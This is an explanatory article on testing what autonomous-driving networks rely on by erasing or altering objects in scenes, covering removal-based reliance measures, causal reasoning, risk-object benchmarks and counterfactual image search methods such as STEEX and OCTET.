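# Changing driving scenes to test what driving networks rely on

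## What it means to test a driving network by changing the scene

A driving network is a neural network that takes in a car's sensor data and outputs a path for the car to follow, or a command to steer and brake. To find out what the network depends on, researchers can change something in the scene and run the network again. For example, suppose the network brakes as the car approaches a crosswalk. A delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, the traffic light beyond is red, and there is a mailbox on the pavement. Any of these, or some combination, could be the reason, and the braking looks the same in every case. So an engineer erases only the van from the camera image and checks whether the planned path still stops short.

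A scene intervention is a deliberate change to one element of the network's input, or of its internal description of the scene, with everything else held fixed. The engineer compares the altered version, called a counterfactual scene, with the original.

### The networks and how they learn

Researchers have run such tests on three kinds of network. An end-to-end planner turns raw sensor input, mainly camera images, into a path or a control command. An object-level planner instead takes a list of objects, each with a position, a heading and a class such as "pedestrian". *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) uses one such planner, PlanT 2.0, which also takes a map of the road layout, the speed limit and the intended route. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path.

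A VLA might output the sentence "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", followed by a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out that this implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing. Either can be true without the other. For instance, the pedestrian might cause the car to slow even if the sentence plays no part in producing the path.

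Most of these networks learn to drive by imitation. Training compares the network's output with what an expert driver did in each recorded situation and adjusts the network until the two roughly agree. The network can reduce its training error by using anything that helps predict the expert's action, including things that merely accompany it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard brake light, which comes on only because the driver has braked. If vans in the recordings tend to stop where people cross, a network could learn to brake for vans. It would also do well on new recordings from the same streets, where vans and pedestrians still appear together.

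Benchmark scores don't show whether a planner uses information about pedestrians. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, give the example of a planner that keeps clear of pedestrians only because its paths are short. It uses no information about them, yet it scores as well as a planner that yields. Deleting the pedestrian from the image distinguishes the two planners, because only the yielding planner's path changes.

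### Reliance by removal

Write x for the scene, f(x) for the path the network plans in it, and i for one object. The network's reliance on that object is

r_i = ||f(x) − f(x without i)||

where the bars stand for the distance between the two paths. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, define reliance this way for end-to-end planners. It is a fact about the network and implies no approval: r_i can be large for the pedestrian and just as large for the mailbox.

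The usual ways to turn two paths into one distance are average displacement (ADE), the mean distance between the paths over time, and final displacement (FDE), the distance between their end points. Suppose the network plans three waypoints, one second apart, on a straight road, so that metres travelled are enough to place each one.

| Time | Van present | Van erased | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
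| 1 s | 5 m | 5 m | 0 m |
| 2 s | 8 m | 10 m | 2 m |
| 3 s | 8 m | 15 m | 7 m |

With the van there, the car stops after 8 m. Without it, the car continues at 5 m per second. ADE is (0 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 3 m, and FDE is 7 m. The formula in *CADET* instead takes the Euclidean length over all the waypoints at once, which gives √(0 + 4 + 49), or about 7.3 m. All three numbers measure the same change of plan, so a figure in metres is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

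None of these measures has a sign, so they don't show the direction of a change. If the two middle columns were swapped, so that the car stopped when the van was gone and drove on when it was there, ADE and FDE would be the same. The measures also depend on how the waypoints are spaced. PlanT 2.0 outputs its steering path as points one metre apart, whatever the speed, so a car that brakes hard along an unchanged route would have an ADE of zero on those points. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez therefore measure the change in planned speed separately. A shift of 3 m is also hard to interpret without knowing the noise floor, which is how much the plan varies when nothing relevant has changed.

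These measures are standard in trajectory forecasting, where they score a prediction against the path the recorded vehicle went on to take. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two plans from the same network, and drops the E for "error", writing AD and FD, to make this clear. The comparison doesn't use a human path, so a large value does not mean that the plan got worse.

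Removing objects one at a time can miss objects that the plan relies on, whichever distance is chosen. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a car waiting to turn left at an intersection where two objects each block the turn. If either one is removed, the other still blocks the turn, so the plan doesn't change and the measured reliance is zero for both. The van and the pedestrian at the crosswalk could mask each other's effect in the same way. The paper instead starts from an empty scene and adds the objects one at a time, which shows that each is enough to stop the car.

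Adding single objects also misses effects that depend on two objects together. A stopped van on an otherwise empty street may only make the car steer around it, but when there is an oncoming car in the other lane, the same van forces it to stop. Testing pairs could reveal such effects, but a scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs.

### Starting from the edit or starting from the action

So far the engineer has picked an edit and measured what the network does. The engineer can also pick a different action and search for an edit that produces it. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that construct an intervention and summarise the model's response from methods that look for a change that alters the decision.

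The search yields a counterfactual explanation, a small and plausible change to the input that changes the model's decision. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) gives the example of a man whose bank refused him a credit card, where the explanation is the smallest change to his income, age and so on that would have led to approval. At the crosswalk, it is a change to the scene that would make the network drive on. The search algorithm tries to bring the output close to the desired one while keeping the change to the input small.

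Searching for a small change to an image that flips a network's output can also produce adversarial perturbations, which are changes to pixel values that are often too faint for a person to notice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) treats these as counterfactuals. *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation* (2021) treats them as different in kind, because an explanation has to be a realistic image with a change that people can perceive. The stricter view seems right for driving, because faint static across the whole frame may well make the network release the brakes without showing an engineer whether the van affected its decision.

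The two directions also give different kinds of answers. Erasing the van measures how much the van affects the network's output, even if the effect is zero. A search might find that a green light and an empty kerb are together enough to get the car moving. Other combinations may also be enough, and the result doesn't show how much the light and the kerb each contributed.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

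Editing a scene helps separate a van's effect on the network's braking from the effects of whatever tends to appear alongside vans. Counting how often the network brakes with and without a van in view would mix these effects, even across the many hours of driving that fleets have recorded.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happened to hold, while doing concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x. The do-operator represents this intervention, which disconnects x from its usual causes. Pearl argues that passive observation alone, however extensive, is not enough to get from seeing to doing.

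Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a two-variable example that also applies to the crosswalk. Suppose half of the recorded scenes contain both a van and a pedestrian, and the other half contain neither. Suppose also that the network brakes exactly when there is a pedestrian, whether or not there is a van. Vans and braking are then perfectly associated in the recordings, because the network brakes in every scene with a van and in none without. If we leave the pedestrians as they were and paste a van into every scene, the network brakes in half of the scenes. It also brakes in half of them if we instead erase every van, so the van has no effect on braking.

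In real recordings the link between van and pedestrian is weaker, but it has the same source. Guo and colleagues call this source scene context, meaning weather, road geometry, traffic density and the quirks of how a company collected its data. Context affects both what surrounds the car and what the expert driver does, so the two are correlated even where neither causes the other.

Much of this literature uses "counterfactual" for what Pearl would call an "intervention". Lusvarghi and Gozalvez use "counterfactual analysis" to mean changing one input while keeping the others fixed, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classes ordinary input perturbation as a counterfactual method. In Pearl's scheme, a counterfactual belongs to the level of imagining and concerns one particular past case, such as whether a car that braked would still have braked had the van not been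 there. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, object to the same loose usage in research on language models. They argue that a true counterfactual has to keep the random draws of the original run and change only the thing in question.

This is easier with software than with people. In Pearl's medical example, nobody can take patients who have already had a drug and see how they would have done without it. An engineer can run a network on the same frame as often as she likes. If the network involves no randomness, or if she fixes the random seed, as Yang and colleagues do for a planner that generates its paths from noise, the edited run also answers the backward-looking question for that frame. If the seeds differ, she has to compare averages over many runs, and she learns only the effect of an intervention.

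### Three claims about the same pedestrian

If erasing a pedestrian from the scene makes the network plan a path straight through the crosswalk, then the pedestrian affected the network's output. This doesn't show that the pedestrian was the reason the human driver in the recording braked, or that a car should brake for that pedestrian. People often confuse these claims, partly because the word "relevant" is used for all of them. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez list rival definitions, in which an object is relevant if failing to detect it would endanger the car, if it matters to a human driver's decisions, or if it made a human driver stop or change lane. They define relevance as the object's impact on what the automated car does.

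*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the general point that notions of importance like these address different questions and are not competing estimates of one quantity. Each therefore needs different evidence. Running the network again can settle the claim about the network, if the edit is clean. Janzing and colleagues note that this kind of causation holds between the inputs and the output of a technical system, and leaves open what causes what outside the computer. Nobody can rerun the human driver, so evidence for why the driver braked has to come from annotators' judgement or from patterns over many drives. Whether the pedestrian ought to matter depends on physics, traffic law and how much caution one wants from a car.

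What a network relies on can differ from what should matter and from why the human driver acted. Guo and colleagues deliberately built a mock planner that brakes for mailboxes, so it relies heavily on something that gives no reason to brake. The planner with the short paths does the opposite and ignores a pedestrian who should affect its plan. The human driver may have stopped because a passenger asked to get out, which no camera recorded. Removal alone therefore can't show that a network's reliance is "spurious". An author who calls it that is also applying an outside standard of what should matter, and that standard needs its own defence.

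### Where to make the change

An engineer can change the camera pixels, a three-dimensional scene, an object list or the network's internal features. Removing a van means something slightly different in each case.

To remove the van by editing pixels, she masks it and fills the gap with generated background, a step known as inpainting. The network then receives the kind of input it was built for, but a person or an image generator has to decide what was behind the van, which at a crosswalk might be another pedestrian. The filled patch itself can also disturb the plan. Editing a three-dimensional scene avoids part of this problem. In a simulator, or in a neural reconstruction (a three-dimensional model learned from a recorded drive), she removes the van and renders every camera view again, so the views agree with one another.

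To remove the van from an object list, she deletes one entry. The edit is exact, and she doesn't have to invent any background. But it tests only the planner that receives the list, not whether a camera system would have detected the van.

Many end-to-end planners hold an internal vector, called an agent query, for each road user they detect. Guo and colleagues define removal as replacing that vector with an average or a blank. On a real planner, they set it to zero and rerun only the final planning stage, which takes little compute. However, the network has already computed its map and its other vectors with the van in view, so these may still contain information about the van. VLAs also allow changes to the text. Manalu and colleagues edit the generated reasoning while keeping the images the same, and in separate runs edit the images and let the model write its reasoning anew.

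*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) warns about drawing conclusions at one level from edits at another. For example, the claim "The system would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothing" is about clothes, but the system's input is pixels, and brightening some pixels need not correspond to any change of clothes. In much the same way, setting a vector to zero need not correspond to removing a van from the scene.

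Tests also differ in what happens after the edit. In an open-loop test, the network plans on fixed recordings, so its plan doesn't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car and so changes what the car sees next. Closed-loop runs can show whether the car hits someone, but the edited and unedited runs diverge once the plans differ, so everything except the edit is held fixed only at the start.

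Open-loop scores have a poor reputation. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a planner's error against the human driver's path barely changed when the planner lost its perception input, because the car's own motion predicts most of that path. This is a problem for scoring against a recording, but much less so for comparing two plans from one network, because a planner that ignored its cameras would show a reliance near zero on everything in view.

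### Saliency maps, attention weights and probes

Three other tools can help find what matters to a network without editing objects in the scene. One of them, a saliency map, shows which input pixels a method scores as important to the output, often by taking the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. A derivative describes the effect of a very slight change in a pixel's value. Under the definitions in Raskutti and colleagues, it can be zero even where a larger change would alter the output.

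An attention weight is the number that a transformer, the type of network PlanT 2.0 uses, applies to one input element when it updates another. It reflects how strongly information about an object is mixed into the plan's internal representation. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez stress that this differs from how far the plan would move if the object were gone.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property, such as a traffic light's colour, from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the planner may not use it.

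## Removing road users from dashcam video to find what made the driver stop

An engineer can investigate why a human driver stopped by testing a network that has learned to predict what drivers do. Li, Chan and Chen (2020) do this in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, where they call an object risky if it influences the driver's behaviour. To find the risky object, they erase each road user in turn from dashcam video and check how far the network's prediction moves from "Stop" towards "Go".

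### A network in place of the driver

The video comes from the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, which holds 104 hours of ordinary driving. Its annotators marked where the driver stopped or deviated and gave a cause. Li and colleagues use four of the six causes (crossing vehicles, crossing pedestrians, parked vehicles and congestion) and leave out signs and red lights. In training, each frame's only label is "Stop" if the driver stopped, yielded or steered around something, and "Go" otherwise. Li and colleagues test on the very few frames in which the dataset marks the responsible object.

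The network takes three frames that cover about one second. A detector finds the vehicles and pedestrians, and a tracker links the boxes around each one across the frames into an object track. The network computes one vector for the whole scene, h_e, and one for each of the N tracked objects. It then joins the scene vector to the average of the object vectors:

g = [h_e, (h_1 + … + h_N) / N]

A few more layers turn g into a Go score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as "Stop".

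An object can affect this score through the image and through its own vector, so removing it takes two steps. The first step masks the object's box in every frame. The image layers are partial convolutions, which compute each value only from unmasked pixels. Values computed from the surroundings gradually fill the masked area as the layers progress, so there is no need to generate a new image without the object. The second step deletes the object's track, which removes its vector from the average. Traffic lights and signs have no tracks because the method assumes that a vehicle or a pedestrian caused the stop.

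### Removing one object at a time

For a frame in which the driver stopped, the algorithm removes the first object from the frames and the track list, reruns the network and records the Go score. It then restores that object and repeats the process for each of the others. Finally, it returns the object whose removal gave the highest Go score.

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane, a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. The scores in this example are invented.

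| Object removed | Go score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Van | 0.31 |
| Pedestrian | 0.78 |
| Oncoming car | 0.09 |

The algorithm returns the pedestrian. Unlike ADE and FDE, the Go score also shows the direction of a change. Removing the oncoming car shifts the score slightly further towards stopping.

However, the algorithm only compares the removals with one another, so it always returns an object. If the light is red, the three scores might be 0.14, 0.16 and 0.12. The prediction stays at "Stop" whichever object is removed, but the algorithm still returns the pedestrian because that removal has the highest score. Similarly, if two pedestrians are crossing and each is enough to stop the car, removing just one doesn't change the prediction. Accepting an answer only when the score passes 0.5 would filter out both cases, but finding the cause in the second case would require removing several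 objects at once.

Li and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with a group of pedestrians. Their method gave each pedestrian a high score, although the driver should still have stopped for the others if any one of them had been absent. They suspected that masking one pedestrian also weakened the traces of her neighbours, because each value in the deeper layers of the network depends on a wider area of the image. To check, they removed the pedestrians one at a time by inpainting them by hand, and ran the network without partial convolutions. Each pedestrian's score fell. The original scores had looked right partly because masking one pedestrian had also removed some of the information about the others. Panda and colleagues use photorealistic inpainting, which is meant to confine the change to the object itself.

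### Training on scenes with missing objects

A network trained only on unmasked frames may react to the hole left by the mask rather than to the object's absence. Li and colleagues therefore also train on masked scenes. When a "Go" frame contains more than one object, they remove one at random and keep the label, assuming that a driver who kept going with a pedestrian on the pavement would also have kept going without one.

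They don't do this with "Stop" frames. To keep the label "Stop", they would have to know which objects they could remove without affecting the driver, and the training data doesn't include this. They also can't remove the responsible object and change the label to "Go". Their example is a driver who waits behind another car at a red light. The annotators name the car as the cause, but without it the driver would still have waited for the light.

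This training raised the full network's mean accuracy in all four scenarios, for example from 34.4% to 43.0% for crossing vehicles and from 24.7% to 39.8% for parked vehicles. The training also makes the test fairer in one respect, because masked frames are no longer out-of-distribution.

But it could teach the network that a mask is itself a sign of "Go", because masks appear only in training frames with that label. The network might learn from the dashboard brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example in much the same way. Every removal would then raise the Go score. If the rise were the same for all objects, the ranking wouldn't change, but a large mask may well have more effect than a small one, which would favour vehicles close to the camera. A control edit could check this by masking a patch of empty road of the same size in a "Stop" frame to see whether the score rises. Because the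 network was trained on masked frames, the results also may not apply to a planner trained on ordinary video, which might respond quite differently to the same mask.

### Accuracy against the human labels

An answer counts as correct if the box around the chosen object overlaps the annotators' box closely enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Mean accuracy is the average accuracy over ten thresholds for this ratio, from 0.5 to 0.95, so a box on the right object scores lower if it fits badly.

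The journal successor, *DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021), tests a larger network on the same 630 frames. The network's input covers almost seven seconds, and it also represents crosswalks, lane markings, traffic lights and the driver's intended manoeuvre. The 2020 paper trained a separate network for each scenario, whereas *DROID* trains one for all four, so their figures are not directly comparable.

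| Mean accuracy (%) | Crossing vehicle (311 frames) | Crossing pedestrian (84) | Parked vehicle (136) | Congestion (99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Predicted driver gaze | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| 2020: attention over objects | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| 2020: attention over pixels, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| 2020: removal | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |
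| *DROID*: highest attention weight | 25.0 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 57.4 |
| *DROID*: removal | 32.5 | 12.9 | 28.4 | 57.5 |

At the loosest threshold, the 2020 method identified the right object in 153 of 311 frames with crossing vehicles, 30 of 84 with pedestrians, 64 of 136 with parked vehicles and 92 of 99 with congestion. It beat the strongest baseline by 7.5 points on average, but most of that lead comes from congestion, and the lead for crossing vehicles is only 1.1 points. That baseline also masks objects and reruns a network, so these results can't be used to compare removal with attention alone.

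*DROID* makes that comparison within a single network. In three of the four scenarios, removal does better than picking the object with the highest attention weight. The two methods do equally well in congestion, although the paper describes removal as significantly better in all four scenarios.

*DROID* also shows that a network can predict the driver's action well without relying on the right object. Training with random removal raised the share of frames in which the network correctly predicted "Stop" or "Go" from 86.2% to 92.6%, but its accuracy at identifying the pedestrian who made the driver stop barely changed, going from 13.2% to 12.9%. The authors suspect an imbalance in the training data, where the detector found about 17 vehicles for every pedestrian.

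### Why congestion should be hard

The 2020 method scores highest in congestion, although one would expect it to do worst there, because removing one road user at a time misses causes that are each enough to make the driver stop. A queue often has several such causes: the car ahead, the car in front of that one and perhaps a red light.

One likely reason is that masking can't reveal what the lead car hides. If that car had been absent, the camera would have recorded the next car in the queue. The masked version fills the gap from the surroundings, and the result may look more like open road. The network's Go score can then rise even though the driver would have had to stop a few metres further on.

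The labels also make the cause easy to find in congestion. According to *DROID*, two annotators boxed the closest object of the type named as the cause, and a third person checked that they agreed. In a queue this is usually the lead car, which is also large and near the middle of the image. Even an ordinary convolutional network without object vectors, tested by blanking out pixels, found it in 87.9% of frames at the loosest threshold. Li and colleagues suggest that crude masking works well here because the target is close and stands out. Their baselines didn't include the obvious rule of choosing the nearest vehicle. So we can learn little from the 81% about whether the driver would have gone on without the lead car.

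### When agreement with the label is evidence

When the method and the annotators choose different objects, the method may still have correctly identified what the network responded to, even if it missed what made the driver stop. In one failure case, a driver about to turn right stopped for a car, but the method selected a white pickup truck. The authors attribute this to the network misjudging where the driver was going. The selection counts as an error in the accuracy figures, yet it may correctly show that the network responded to the wrong vehicle.

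When the method and the annotators could easily have picked different road users, a match between them supports the claims about both the network and the driver. In another scene, three pedestrians are crossing in different directions and the driver intends to turn left. The method picks the pedestrian on the left, as the annotators did. If the three are about equally large and close, it's hard to see how the method would get this right by accident. The match is then some evidence that the network relies on that pedestrian and that the driver stopped for her.

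A match between the annotators' answer and the method's supports neither claim if something else explains both answers. Suppose a driver stops for a red light behind another car, and the network also predicts "Stop" because of the light. The annotators box the car because it is the closest vehicle. Masking the car leaves the largest hole in the image and raises the Go score slightly more than any other removal, so the method also selects the car, even though neither the driver nor the network was responding to it. It is also possible for only one claim to be true, for example if the network relies on the lead car but the driver stopped for the light.

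### Labels for what a driver should watch

In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) compare removal with a different kind of human label. They showed 409 short overhead clips from the CARLA driving simulator to 188 people with US driving licences. At least five people judged each clip, marking the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they had to take over the car at that moment. An object counted as important if at least three people marked it. The labels therefore cover what ought to matter to a driver, including cars that do not yet affect the plan.

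For each vehicle, the method deletes the laser-scanner points inside its box, reruns a planner called LAV and measures how far the planned waypoints move. It also changes the vehicle's predicted motion so that it brakes hard, speeds up or changes lane, and checks whether it would then come too close to the car. The vehicle's score is the larger of the two results, after scaling. The method ranks pedestrians only by distance.

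The measure is average precision, which reaches 1 when the important objects all rank above the rest. The combined method scores 0.710, but removal alone scores only 0.466, below both distance to the car (0.630) and the attention weights of PlanT, an object-level planner (0.572). A car in the next lane may have no effect on the current plan and still deserve attention because it could change lanes, so removal's low score doesn't show that it measures the planner's reliance badly. Without the lane-change test, the combined score falls to 0.565.

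In one clip, removing a black truck made the planner slow down. The removal score ignores the direction of a change, so it counted the truck as important. Gupta and colleagues treat the slowdown as an error in the planner's predicted path and suggest that such cases can help find situations where driving systems behave unexpectedly.

### Scenes with a scripted cause

In a simulator, researchers can also decide in advance what the driver will have to respond to, so the label doesn't depend on an annotator's guess about the driver's reasons. For *RiskBench*, Kung, Yang and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people act out scripted encounters in CARLA, with one driving the car and the other playing, for example, a vehicle that turns across its path. They then added other road users whose paths don't interfere with the car. They also varied the weather and lighting, which brought the total to 6,916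 scenarios, including collisions, static obstacles and uneventful drives.

Kung and colleagues tested ten methods, including the 2020 removal method. The main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged objects that are true risks) with recall (the share of true risks that the method flags). The removal method scored 33.4. An attention-based method by members of the same group scored 16.6, but a rule that flags everything within 10 m of the car scored 53.6. The removal method raised fewer false alarms than the distance rule in uneventful scenes (4.7% against 15.2%) but missed most of the true risks. Kung and colleagues attribute these misses to training on "Stop" and "Go" labels alone. The removal method identified the risk consistently over the last second before the critical moment in only 6.9% of cases.

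They also hid everything except the flagged objects from a planner and let it drive. In obstacle scenes, the planner crashed in 39.4% of runs when only the objects flagged by the 2020 method were visible, and in 5.3% when only the true risk was visible.

Part of the weakness seems to come from editing camera images. *Potential Fields as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification* (Pao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the removal test but applies it to a map seen from above. The map has high values around road users and lane lines, and lower values towards the car's destination. To remove a vehicle, the method deletes its contribution to the map. On RiskBench this raised F1 from 41.0 to 61.3 and cut computing time by 88%. Both F1 figures use the threshold that gives each method its best result, so they aren't comparable with the 33.4 above. Giving the 2020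 method a prediction of where the driver was heading raised its score to 49.5, which fits the failure with the white pickup truck.

By August 2026 the original method had become a baseline that newer systems easily beat. *RiskWorld* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 63.0 on RiskBench for a model that predicts how each object will move relative to the car, compared with 33.4 for the 2020 method and 53.6 for the 10 m rule. The model learns directly from labels of which object is the risk. This suits a warning system, but the model's scores don't measure how much any planner's path depends on an object.

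## Searching for the smallest scene change that reverses a driving decision

Erasing a traffic light can show that a network relies on it, but not whether its red colour matters. An engineer could test this by repainting the light green, but she would first have to suspect that the colour matters. To find a counterfactual explanation, she instead chooses the decision she wants the network to make, and an algorithm searches for a small change to the image that produces it. Driving researchers have mostly used this method to explain image classifiers, which take one dashcam image and output the probability of an action such as "Move Forward".

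### The cost of a change

Let M be the classifier, x^I the original image and y the decision the engineer wants to see. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, start from the problem of finding the image x that minimises

L_decision(M(x), y) + λ L_dist(x^I, x)

The first term, the decision loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. The second is the distance between the new image and the original, weighted by λ.

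Suppose the classifier predicts "Stop" at a red light with a car waiting ahead, and y is "Move Forward". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Change | Probability of "Move Forward" | Decision loss | Distance | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.3 | Total if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 3.51 | 0 | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.51 |
| Light turns green | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 5.36 |
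| Light turns green, car's brake lights go off | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 12.55 |

With λ at 0.3, changing only the light to green gives the lowest total. With λ at 0.1, the search also switches off the brake lights, although the green light was enough to reverse the decision. With λ at 5, the unchanged image has the lowest total, so the decision stays at "Stop". Jacob and colleagues used 0.3, the highest value that still reversed almost every decision on their training images.

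### Why the search doesn't run over pixels

A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels has 393,216 numbers, and a search that can adjust each of them slightly tends to produce an adversarial perturbation. Such a perturbation solves the problem above very well, because its decision loss is low and its distance is tiny, but it doesn't explain the decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but differ in what the changes mean.

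Jacob and colleagues therefore search among the images that a generator can draw. A generator G is a network that turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. The search now looks for the code that minimises

L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ L_dist(z^I, z)

where z^I is the code that reproduces the original image as closely as possible. At each step, the algorithm draws the image G(z), runs the classifier on it and computes how a small change in each number of z would affect the total. It then adjusts z and repeats. The generator and the classifier both stay fixed. After the last step, G(z) is the counterfactual image.

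The generator was trained on real street scenes, so it tends to produce cars, roads and lights, and can't easily produce faint static. Changing one number in z may also alter something a person would recognise, such as the colour of a light. Both properties make the search less likely to return a meaningless change, but don't rule it out.

### STEEX: one appearance code for each class

In STEEX, a segmentation network labels each pixel as one of 20 classes, such as road, car or building. An encoder computes one appearance code z_c for each class c, and the generator redraws the scene from the label map and these codes. The search changes the codes but not the map. The distance is the squared difference between each code and its original value, summed over all classes.

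A traffic light can therefore turn green and brake lights can fade, but a car can't move or disappear. Jacob and colleagues restricted the changes this way because, on a busy street, so many changes could reverse a decision that the user would have to sort through them.

Jacob and colleagues tested STEEX on a classifier that predicts "Move Forward" or "Stop/Slow down". The classifier was trained on BDD-OIA, a set of 20,000 dashcam scenes in which annotators marked the actions each situation allows. The test images came from BDD100k, the larger collection that BDD-OIA extends. The search reversed more than 99.5% of decisions, for this classifier and for four others that classify faces.

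The STEEX paper measures realism by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. On driving scenes, STEEX scored 58.8, against 141.6 for an earlier method called Progressive Exaggeration. Another earlier method, DiVE, produced almost uniformly grey images. Redrawing the scenes with STEEX's generator, without searching for a change, already gives an FID of 56.3, so nearly all of the lost realism comes from the redrawing. The paper's measures of closeness to the original image, such as whether a recognition network still identifies the same person, apply only to faces.

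The engineer can also restrict the search to chosen classes. In one scene, the unrestricted search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of a stopped car ahead. When Jacob and colleagues let the search change only traffic lights, the decision still became "Move Forward", even though the stopped car was blocking the way. The unrestricted result did not reveal this potentially dangerous fault.

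Restricting the search to buildings showed that a green or red gleam on a facade could also reverse the decision. The classifier may be mistaking the gleam for a traffic light. The gleam was not in the original image, so the test shows that such a gleam would mislead the classifier, but not that the buildings contributed to the original decision.

Jacob and colleagues used faces to check whether STEEX's explanations differ between classifiers that rely on different things. They trained three classifiers to judge whether a person looks young, one on images showing only the top of the face, one on the middle and one on the bottom. STEEX changed hats and hair more for the top classifier than for the other two, noses, glasses and eyes more for the middle one, and necks more for the bottom one. The researchers didn't run this test on a driving classifier or ask people to use the explanations.

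For this comparison they measured how far each class's code moved, but they warn that these distances can't be compared between classes, because each code may have its own scale. The search has the same problem, since it adds up the squared changes without rescaling them. If the code for cars has to change more than the code for traffic lights to produce an equally visible change, the search will favour changing the lights even if the classifier relies on both equally.

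All cars in a scene also share one code. In one example, the brake lights of the car ahead changed more than those of a car to the side. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to rely mostly on the car ahead, but the difference could also come from how the generator renders the two cars from their shared code.

### OCTET: objects that can move

A search that can't change the scene's layout can't find that a decision depended on the car ahead being too close. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) represents the scene as 40 movable "blobs". Each blob k has five numbers, φ_k, for its position and shape, and a vector, ψ_k, for its appearance. The generator paints the blobs as ellipses and turns the result into a street scene. It doesn't paint blobs whose size is zero or negative, so the search can also add and remove objects.

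The generator learned without labels for what each blob represents. To find the blobs that represent cars, Zemni and colleagues removed each blob in turn and used a segmentation network to count how many car pixels disappeared.

The distance from the original scene, marked q, is

Σ_k ( ‖φ_k − φ_k^q‖₁ + ‖ψ_k − ψ_k^q‖₁ )

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose that moving one car by 4 units reverses the decision, and so does moving four cars by 1 unit each. Both cost 4 under this formula. Under a squared distance like the one in STEEX, the first would cost 16 and the second only 4, so the search would spread the change over many objects. Zemni and colleagues chose absolute differences to keep the number of changed objects small.

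Zemni and colleagues explained the decisions of a classifier that separately predicts whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. In one scene where the classifier allowed a left turn, the search found that either moving a yellow car to the left or painting a double line on the road would reverse this decision. In another, the classifier didn't predict "Stop" although the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on. It would have predicted "Stop" if that car had been closer and its lights clearer. Adding a second car with brake lights elsewhere in the scene also produced "Stop", which they hadn't expected.

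The success rate depends on how strongly the search penalises distance. For the left-turn output, it ranged from about 80% to 100% across the settings Zemni and colleagues tried for OCTET and STEEX. OCTET's images had a lower FID than STEEX's, even though its generator needed no segmentation labels. They also stayed closer to the originals when OCTET was allowed to change only appearance, as STEEX does. Closeness was measured with LPIPS, which compares the features a vision network extracts from two images and is 0 when the images are identical.

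Before searching, OCTET has to find a code that reproduces the original photograph. An encoder produces a first estimate, and optimisation then refines it to match the photograph more closely, both in the image and in the classifier's internal features. The classifier makes the same decision on the redrawn image in 91.3% of cases, so in roughly one image in eleven, redrawing reverses the decision before the search begins. Agreement falls to 73.0% if the optimisation leaves out the classifier's features.

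Most of the difference between the photograph and the counterfactual image also comes from this step. The redrawn images have an average LPIPS of 0.423 from the photographs, and the counterfactual images score between about 0.4 and 0.5. The redrawn image is therefore a better comparison for the counterfactual image than the photograph is. It serves as a control edit because it has passed through the same generator without any deliberate change.

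### Whether the explanations help people

A high success rate and a low FID don't show that people learn anything true about the classifier. Zemni and colleagues tested whether they do by deliberately training a flawed classifier for the "Turn Right" label. A car on either side of the road could affect its decision, although only the right side should matter.

Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning each saw 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and half of the volunteers also saw OCTET's counterfactual images. All of them then predicted the classifier's decisions for 12 new images without explanations. The classifier was correct on only half of the images in each set, so volunteers couldn't do well just by judging whether a right turn was possible.

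| | With OCTET (20 people) | Without (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the classifier's decision | 70% | 52.5% |
| Mentioned "left" when describing its behaviour | 65% | 0% |

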